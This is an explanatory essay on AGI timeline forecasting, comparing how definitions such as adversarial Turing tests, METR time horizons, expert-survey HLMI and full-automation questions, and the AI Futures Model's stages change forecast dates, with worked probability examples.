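AI forecaster Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) uses the idea that an examiner who can ask anything for two hours can test much more than a fixed list of questions can. "Long" means at least two hours of conversation. "Informed" means that the judges and the human competitors are experts on how current AI works and fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges seriously try to identify the AI and the humans seriously try to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of its human competitors.

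That pass mark is more generous than it sounds. With five human competitors, the AI only has to rank above one of them in the opinion of half the judges. It can therefore pass even if the judges correctly rank it last half the time, which is three times as often as the one in six we would expect if they could not tell the difference. With a single human competitor, the same rule is much stricter, because at least half of the judges must find the AI more human than the person. We would expect that result if they were guessing at random.

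Barnett's test is closer to the typical bar. A judge can invent a card game, show the AI a puzzling picture if the format allows it, or return to something it said an hour ago, much as Legg's team would search for failures. But two hours is too short to find out whether the AI can learn a job over several months. To pass as human, the AI must also hide abilities that people lack, such as multiplying eight-digit numbers instantly. A system could meet the typical bar in every respect and still fail because its developers had trained it never to claim to be human.

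The question was unresolved in October 2025, but other forecasters have adopted the test. Manifold's *AGI When?* treats it as one acceptable version of the "high quality" Turing test that will decide the market.

The Metaculus user Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, proposed an exam in which the machine does not have to pretend to be human. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The exam lasts two hours, the interviewers choose questions that favour the students, and everyone may use the internet. A neutral marker scores the answers without knowing who wrote them. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

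The students are experts, but the machine does not have to match them in their own fields. Suppose that a third of the questions come from each subject, and that every student scores 90% in their own subject and 40% in the other two, for an average of about 57%. A machine that scored 60% in all three would beat every student overall, while scoring 30 percentage points below each of them in their own subject.

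Most adults would do badly on such an exam, so this milestone is above the typical bar in knowledge. It is also narrower, because it leaves out most of the ordinary things a person can do. Overall, it is much nearer the typical bar than the potential one, since good graduate students are far below Einstein's level and two hours is too short to develop an original theory. As of November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 96% chance of happening before 2040, and the question was still open.

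The 2016 criteria let the students search the internet, but search engines now answer questions with AI. Under the rules of Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, the test's administrator should remove such answers from the search results. If nobody holds the exam, the market's creator will resolve the market based on how likely they think an existing AI would be to pass. This ensures an answer, but forecasters then have to predict the creator's opinion as well as the machine's ability.

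### How long would an expert need?

Each of these questions has a single threshold. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested in 2023 thinking of AGI as a spectrum instead. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. These are some of his examples.

| Time | Tasks |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognising an object in a picture, or hearing that a sentence is ungrammatical |
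| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, or giving reasons for an opinion |
| One hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, or learning the rules of a new game |
| One day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper, or developing a new app |
| One month | Founding a company, supervising a large project, or making a new scientific discovery |

Ngo thinks long tasks are harder mainly because both people and AI find it difficult to stay coherent over time. He compares AI with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. A one-minute AGI could be well short of the typical bar, since typical people can work on a task for much longer than a minute. A one-month AGI would be well above the typical bar and would have begun to do the kind of work that the potential bar requires, though it would still only have to beat most experts.

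He also expects that any system that can match experts at long tasks will be far better than any human at short ones. To describe superintelligence, he adds the number of people as a second variable. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*, and he usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

Ngo believed that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs. Among other things, he thought AI would more likely than not be able to design, program and distribute whole apps on its own by the end of 2025. That prediction was largely right. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that in late 2025 Anthropic said its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an app resembling the office messaging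 service Slack. This was Anthropic's own account, and Ngo's prediction also included distributing the app.

His prediction of award-winning short stories came true early, if read generously. In 2023 Shen Yang, a professor in Beijing, won a prize in a Chinese science fiction contest with a story he made by prompting an AI many times and selecting from the results.

Ngo also predicted that AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, but it did not. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Anthropic's best public model at the end of 2025 completed about 66%, while people had completed about 72%. Video generators still made short clips that people had to join together, so AI could not really produce a coherent five-minute film by itself. No contest has been broad enough to settle his claims that AI would write better plans than any human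 and review papers better than most reviewers.

This record is partly explained by the form of the predictions. Some needed only one good app or one prize to come true, while a single failure could prove the one about ten-minute tasks false. Ngo was more cautious about mathematics, where he expected AI to have proved at least one new theorem but the best humans to still be ahead. That seems right for the end of 2025, but within a year AI had helped to settle a problem that, according to Rodriguez, had been unsolved for 87 years.

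### METR's time horizon

Nobody has tested a t-AGI on most cognitive tasks. METR comes closest by estimating a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the AI takes. Claude's 30 hours of work on an app is therefore not a time horizon, and an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

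METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The formula is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

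Here *P* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half.

At the 80% horizon, *P* is 0.8, so the gap between log₂ *h* and log₂ *t* is ln 4 / *β*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average *β* of roughly 0.6, which makes the gap about 2.3. Since each unit of log₂ is a doubling, the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^2.3, or about five. This fits METR's figures for GPT-5 well, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon would be about 200 times shorter than at 50%, or roughly 40 seconds for GPT-5. METR does not publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks to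 measure one accurately.

A model's time horizon can be an afternoon's work or less than a minute's, depending on the reliability we require. A person we would trust with a two-hour job usually finishes it, so the horizon at 50% reliability is useful for tracking progress but a poor guide to whether an AI meets the bar of what people typically do.

It also hides differences between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success was uncertain only on that last group.

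Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model cannot do, and it was running out of them. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new collection as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* adds that METR had guessed the human times for long tasks more often than it had measured them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its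 chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

In November 2026, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. If a working week is 40 hours and success rates still fall with task length as they did before, the length of task that these models finish 80% of the time would be about one working day. The new figure also depends on tasks for which METR has only estimated how long people would take.

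### How far is this from "most cognitive tasks"?

Most of the tasks used to measure these horizons involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similarly rapid progress in other fields but from very different starting points. In 2025, horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a one-week horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another job.

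The tasks are also unusually tidy, even for software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can mark all of them, that none involve working with or against anyone else, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR lists these limitations itself. It also warns that its human times are for somebody new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and that an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. Witkin is right that we cannot read the chart as a measure of general ability, but he goes too far when he concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. The same tasks give a consistent comparison between models, and a system that can do a week of programming is plainly more useful than one that can do a minute.

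Evidence from inside AI companies supports his worry. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds far shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. These data differ from METR's because staff choose which jobs to give the AI. If they give it harder jobs as models improve, its success rate on jobs of a given length will rise less than its ability does. Still, a gap in this direction is what one would expect if tidy tasks make models look more capable than they are on real work.

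METR's November update included some tasks that a computer cannot grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to what "most cognitive tasks" suggests, but they are much harder to turn into a forecasting question because an outsider cannot check the results as easily as checking whether a program runs.

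## How far do forecast dates move when the definition changes?

A forecaster can consistently expect AI to match ordinary people by 2030 and the greatest scientists by 2045, but swapping those dates would be a mistake. Under the *coherence rule*, if any AI that meets bar B must also meet bar A, the probability of B by any date cannot exceed the probability of A by that date, and the median date for B cannot be earlier than the median date for A. This is because every future in which an AI meets B by 2040, for example, is also one in which an AI meets A by 2040. If meeting either bar guarantees meeting the other, both must have the same median date.

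The rule settles the order of the two dates but not the gap between them. Someone who expects AI to reach the potential bar a week after the typical bar follows the rule, and so does someone who expects the gap to last a century. The rule also applies only to one person's beliefs, or to one group's beliefs at one time. Two groups can give dates in the wrong order without anyone being inconsistent, because they may disagree about how fast AI is improving. This makes surveys of AI researchers hard to compare, since a new survey often differs from earlier ones in the definition, the people and the year.

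### From most professions to every task

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 2012–2013 survey that introduced the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They avoided "human-level" because they thought it would put some researchers off. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they did not know what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. An AI could do the few dozen jobs that employ most of a country's workers and still be unable to do most of the thousands of rarer ones.

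Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The date for a 50% chance depended partly on who answered, even though everyone was given the same definition. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, also had a median of 2040, but the 29 who came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only those 29 were leading experts in AI, and that the AGI researchers were the keenest to reply.

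Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were, once HLMI existed, to greatly surpass "the performance of every human in most professions" within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Of the survey questions here, this one comes closest to measuring the gap between the typical and potential bars. It isn't an exact match, because it covers only most professions but requires AI to be far better than anyone at them. Respondents couldn't break the coherence rule, because the question counts years from the arrival of HLMI. The groups disagreed about this gap too. The median for thirty years was 90% among the AGI researchers and 50% among the most-cited authors.

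In a much smaller survey, which Müller and Bostrom describe, 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference dated three milestones. They gave 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The dates are weak evidence because the respondents were few, probably enthusiastic and not anonymous. But the same people dated all three milestones, so the fifteen years between the first and the last reflect how they judged the milestones, not a difference in who was asked.

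AI Impacts kept the name HLMI for its own surveys but defined it more strictly. Machines must do *every* task without human help, better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone uses them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of these surveys, conducted in 2016. The 352 respondents, about a fifth of those contacted, were researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061.

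That is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's date. The coherence rule requires this order, because a machine that beats workers at every task can also do most professions as well as a typical person. But the harder definition may not explain the 21-year gap, because a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)*, used a considerably easier definition than AI Impacts and still arrived at 2060. It required machines, collectively, to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Either its respondents were more pessimistic than those of 2016, or researchers pay less attention to the difference between "every" and "90%" than the people who write definitions.

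When AI Impacts repeated its own question with almost the same wording, the forecast date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Between the two surveys, companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

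The fourth survey brought the date forward again, to 2042. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) says the answers date from December 2024. They therefore don't reflect anything that happened in AI in 2025 or 2026. Only 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

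### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In each survey, AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents about "full automation of labour", defined as the point when somebody could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same as for HLMI. A post by a former AI Impacts employee, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, compares the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives the dates for the fourth.

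| Survey answered in | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* repeats both dates for 2023.

The respondents put full automation decades later than HLMI, though the two should have nearly the same date. An occupation such as accountancy consists of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation that way too. By the coherence rule, full automation must then be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. Only HLMI could come later, since people may do some tasks that belong to no occupation.

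Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. If everyone considers full automation at least as likely as HLMI by a given date, the average probability for full automation must be at least as high as for HLMI, and two large random groups should show the same order, apart from small chance differences. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation, and chance does not explain a 69-year gap between groups that large.

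The estimate of 2116 is itself doubtful. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For full automation, the second half gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their estimates for the next century come from a curve that AI Impacts fitted to their answers. The curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually, which some of them may not believe.

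*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the original answers, which still show the gap. The median answer for how long it would take to reach a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. The median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a disaster could have considered full automation less likely without being inconsistent. But someone who gave the average answers for 20 years ahead, about 35% for HLMI and 12% for full automation, would have to put the chance of a major disruption at roughly two in three or higher. The chance of full automation must be at least 35% multiplied by the chance that nothing disrupts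 science, and that product stays below 12% only if the chance of no disruption is at most about a third. The former AI Impacts employee doubts that most respondents read the wording closely enough for it to matter, and that seems right.

Another possible explanation is that people thought about adoption when they read "full automation of labour", despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. A firm might keep human staff long after it could replace them. The mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), wrongly describes the full-automation question as requiring "economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that report and people checked it, but the error remained. Reading the question this way could explain many years of the 69-year gap, but it could explain the whole gap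 only if respondents expected companies to keep employing people for most of a lifetime after machines had become better and cheaper at everything.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, the HLMI date would be closer to a forecast for AGI in Legg's sense, which leaves out bodily skill. Other parts of the same survey are evidence against this suggestion. Folding laundry was one of the example tasks, and respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and science, with 77, although few jobs in either depend on dexterity.

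A better explanation, suggested by the answers about the last occupations, is that the two groups had different kinds of work in mind. People asked about full automation first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be especially hard to automate. The HLMI group had estimated dates for four tasks from a list of 39, most of which respondents expected AI to be able to do within ten years. Somebody who has just imagined replacing a research mathematician may well give a later date for "everything" than somebody who has just imagined a machine folding shirts. The word "task" also suggests something short and well specified, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities that nobody has written down. The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is likewise that the gap comes from what people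 imagine a task to be.

If this is right, "every task" made people think of something like a long list of ordinary chores, and "every occupation" made them think of the hardest thing any professional does. The literal definitions barely differ, but what people pictured may have differed almost as much as Legg's two bars. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people both questions, or by checking whether people who happened to get harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI. According to Portfolio, the latest survey still does not explain the gap.

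Most readers hear of only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. AI Impacts had itself given a headline date for HLMI in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and admitted that leaving out the full-automation answers biased that date.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers to both questions, which gives a median of 2073. This stops people from choosing whichever date suits them, and AI Impacts already combines answers to differently worded questions within each category. But a date in the middle represented very few respondents' views in 2023. Adamczewski found that many considered full automation almost certain by dates around 2080 and 2100, while many others considered it almost impossible by then. The combined median is therefore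 more useful as a warning against relying on 2047 alone than as a prediction.

### Top professionals and Metaculus questions

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a much more precise and, in some ways, much more demanding definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This bar is well above the typical professional but below the best one. A footnote to the same article instead describes it as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which would be close to defining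 AGI by what people can achieve at their best.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The panel's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. An expert who gave all of the median answers would have an overall chance of AGI by 2050 of 40% (80% of 50%). For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance (the chance if AGI arrives before 2100) has to be 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057.

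The panel was also predicting its own opinions, because the question was when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. If experts take several years to agree, the date will be several years too late. Forecasts of this kind are easy to misreport. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected an earlier report after a critic noticed that it had presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario as the closest match.

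Forecasters on Metaculus expect the site's own milestones much sooner. On 26 July 2026, its list of questions on AGI showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The first date is close to Legg's for minimal AGI. The order is plausible, but the coherence rule does not require it, since a system could hold a two-hour conversation and build the model car without learning *Montezuma's Revenge*.

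### What the definition explains

Side by side, the dates range from 2028 to 2061, even without the ones for full automation.

| Source | Asked in | What AI has to do | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
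| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weak question | July 2026 | Four tests, most of them within reach of ordinary people | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | July 2026 | Four harder tests, one of them physical | 2032 |

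We can't isolate the effect of a definition by subtracting one row's date from another's. For example, AI Impacts' definition is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, but by December 2024 its date was only two years later. The twelve years of progress between the surveys had almost offset the effect of the harder definition.

The rows for 2024 and 2026 seem to break the coherence rule if "better than human workers" means better than all of them. A machine that does every task better than every worker must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional at office work. HLMI should then come no earlier than the panel's AGI, apart from any delay before a company sells the system and the panel agrees about it. Yet HLMI's date is eight years earlier, or about fifteen if we count the chance that AGI never arrives this century. If "human workers" means typical workers, HLMI doesn't entail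 the panel's AGI, so the dates don't conflict. AI Impacts did not say which it meant. Even on the stricter reading, the dates probably differ because researchers who publish at machine learning conferences and the institute's panel expect different rates of progress.

The date of the survey can matter as much as the definition. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, even though the question's wording stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for Metaculus's weak and strong questions went from about fifty years away to about five, although Metaculus also made the strong question somewhat easier.

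Forecast dates also move when the definition stays the same but the question is asked differently. In 2023, people asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked for its probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate.

To measure the effect of the definition alone, a survey must ask the same group, or groups chosen at random from the same people, about different bars at the same time. Few surveys do this. Conference-goers surveyed in 2009 expected machines to take 15 years to get from the level of a child's exam to that of a Nobel Prize. Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought machines would probably go from typical human performance to far surpassing everyone in most professions in less than 30 years. Asking AI Impacts' full-automation question changed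 the date by 56 to 104 years, but we cannot tell how much of that came from the definition and how much from the preceding questions.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, 20 years before the conditional date for AGI. Superforecasters said 2028 and members of the public said 2037, so the date varied by nine years depending on who was asked. If recent reports are right that models can complete half of the tasks that take people a working week, AI may already have come close to this milestone in 2026. The experts' date for AGI could also be too late, although progress in software may not carry over to every other office job.

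People would still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive even if they shared a definition. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the date. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

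## How are forecasts built from a sequence of thresholds?

Surveys that ask about each threshold separately can produce dates in an impossible order, as AI Impacts found when it asked about tasks and occupations. A forecaster can avoid this by putting the thresholds in order, estimating when AI will reach the first, and then estimating the time from each threshold to the next. The dates stay in order as long as none of these intervals is negative.

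Legg's forecast uses two thresholds, minimal AGI and full AGI. On the Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, as he had on his blog in 2009. He expected full AGI "three, four, five, six years later", and within a decade.

Adding the gap to 2028 gives a date for full AGI between 2031 and 2034, but only if minimal AGI arrives in 2028 itself. Legg thinks there is an even chance that it will arrive later, in which case full AGI would be later too. His "within a decade" also depends on when minimal AGI arrives. If the gap is at least three years, full AGI by the end of 2035 requires minimal AGI by the end of 2032. To calculate a probability for full AGI, we need to know how likely minimal AGI is to arrive in each year, and Legg gave a probability for only one date.

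### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks minimal AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2028, 2030 or 2035, and that full AGI is equally likely to follow 3, 4, 5 or 6 years later. If the gap does not depend on when minimal AGI arrives, there are 16 equally likely combinations. The table shows when full AGI arrives in each.

| Minimal AGI | Gap of 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
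|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 2028 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
| 2030 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
| 2035 | 2038 | 2039 | 2040 | 2041 |

Five of the 16 dates are 2032 or earlier, so the chance of full AGI by 2032 is 31%. Eight are 2033 or earlier, so the chance by 2033 is 50%. In general, the chance of full AGI by year *T* is

*P*(full AGI by *T*) = Σ *P*(minimal AGI in year *m*) × *P*(gap is at most *T* − *m*, if minimal AGI arrives in *m*)

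where the sum covers every possible year *m*. For 2032, the four terms are ¼ × ¾, ¼ × ½, 0 and 0, which add up to 5/16.

The condition inside the last bracket matters because the gap may well depend on when minimal AGI arrives. If minimal AGI comes early because AI is improving quickly, that progress should also shorten the gap. Suppose the gap is 3 or 4 years if minimal AGI arrives by 2028, and 5 or 6 years if it arrives later. Each length still has a 25% chance overall, but the chance of full AGI by 2032 rises from 31% to 50%.

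Reaching the typical bar early could also lengthen the gap between it and full AGI. A laboratory might reach that bar by training its AI on examples of almost everything ordinary people do, but this training would not help much with inventing new physics. If the gap is 5 or 6 years after an early arrival and 3 or 4 years after a late one, the chance of full AGI by 2032 is only 13%.

| How the gap depends on the arrival date | By 2032 | By 2033 | By 2034 | By 2036 |
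|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31% | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Early arrival, short gap | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Early arrival, long gap | 13% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Three forecasters with these views would give identical answers to separate questions about minimal AGI and the gap, yet one of them thinks full AGI by 2032 is about four times as likely as another does. A staged forecast is incomplete unless it includes the dependence between the two, and Legg's does not.

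### A sequence that runs through AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from a different threshold. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI might automate AI research and then improve beyond human ability. The model's main stages are:

| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Do all the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI, replacing its entire coding staff |
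| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all of the company's AI research and development, making its human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Outdo the company's top researcher by twice as much as that researcher outdoes the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Perform at least as well as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Outdo the best humans by twice as much as they outdo the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

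This ASI has to outdo the best individuals, whereas the ASI of Genewein and colleagues has to outperform very large groups of experts.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains why the sequence begins with AI research in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. As AI improves, it gets better at the research that improves it, so progress could speed up. In *AI 2027*, this feedback loop takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

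The December 2025 version of the simulation predicted when an automated coder would arrive by extending METR's measured trend in time horizons. The forecasters had to guess how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had cut his guess from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon, both at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

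In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one of which uses company revenue. Its preferred method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI does not help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

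The result is sensitive to how much AI helps programmers now, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, but they may overestimate it. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. If the other two estimates stay the same, the forecast for an automated coder ranges from 13 months with a current uplift of 4 to 44 months with an uplift of 1.04.

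A reader of the AI Futures Project blog raised a more basic objection, that speeding up programmers is different from replacing them. If AI makes each programmer 100 times faster but cannot work without one, a company with no programmers still produces nothing. Somebody replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable sign of how close it is to doing everything. That is plausible for much of the work, but deciding what the program should do may be the last part to be automated, and uplift could become very large before AI can do that.

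The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the numbers for each method. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### From coding to research, and from research to everything

An automated researcher needs coding ability and also what the AI Futures Project calls *research taste*, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The time between automating coding and automating research depends on how good AI's taste is when it automates coding, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. That speedup is limited because experiments also need computing power. If a project spends 40% of its time writing code and 60% waiting for experiments,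 instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

Once AI has automated research, further progress speeds up as AI gets better at choosing experiments and slows down as good ideas become harder to find. If AI's choices improve fast enough, each doubling of its capabilities takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the previous one, ten doublings take a little over two years. If each takes 20% longer instead, they take 13 years. A six-month first doubling can therefore be followed by accelerating or slowing progress, and the simulation produces both.

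Genewein and colleagues point out that growth of the accelerating kind would become infinite in a finite time if nothing stopped it, so something must slow it down in any real system, though they do not know when. One possible cause, from a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, is limits on doing research in parallel, which could cause a delay even after AI has automated research. If each step depends on the result of the last, a million AI researchers cannot do a million days of one researcher's work in a day.

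Forecasters can include such limits by adjusting the gap directly. In the August update, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the simulation left out research steps that must happen one after another, so he made the gap between the automated coder and TED-AI at least six months in a quarter of its runs. He also capped the gap at two, five or ten years in some runs because AI might speed up computer chip production, an effect the simulation leaves out.

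People can agree about when the first threshold will be reached and disagree about how long the next will take. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expects the automated coder to arrive earlier than Lifland does, and TED-AI to arrive later. Lifland says on the AI Futures Project blog that the biggest reason he and Kokotajlo disagree about progress after the automated coder is that they expect research taste to improve at different speeds. A single date for AGI would hide this disagreement, which experiments on research taste could help settle.

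### The latest dates

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier still.

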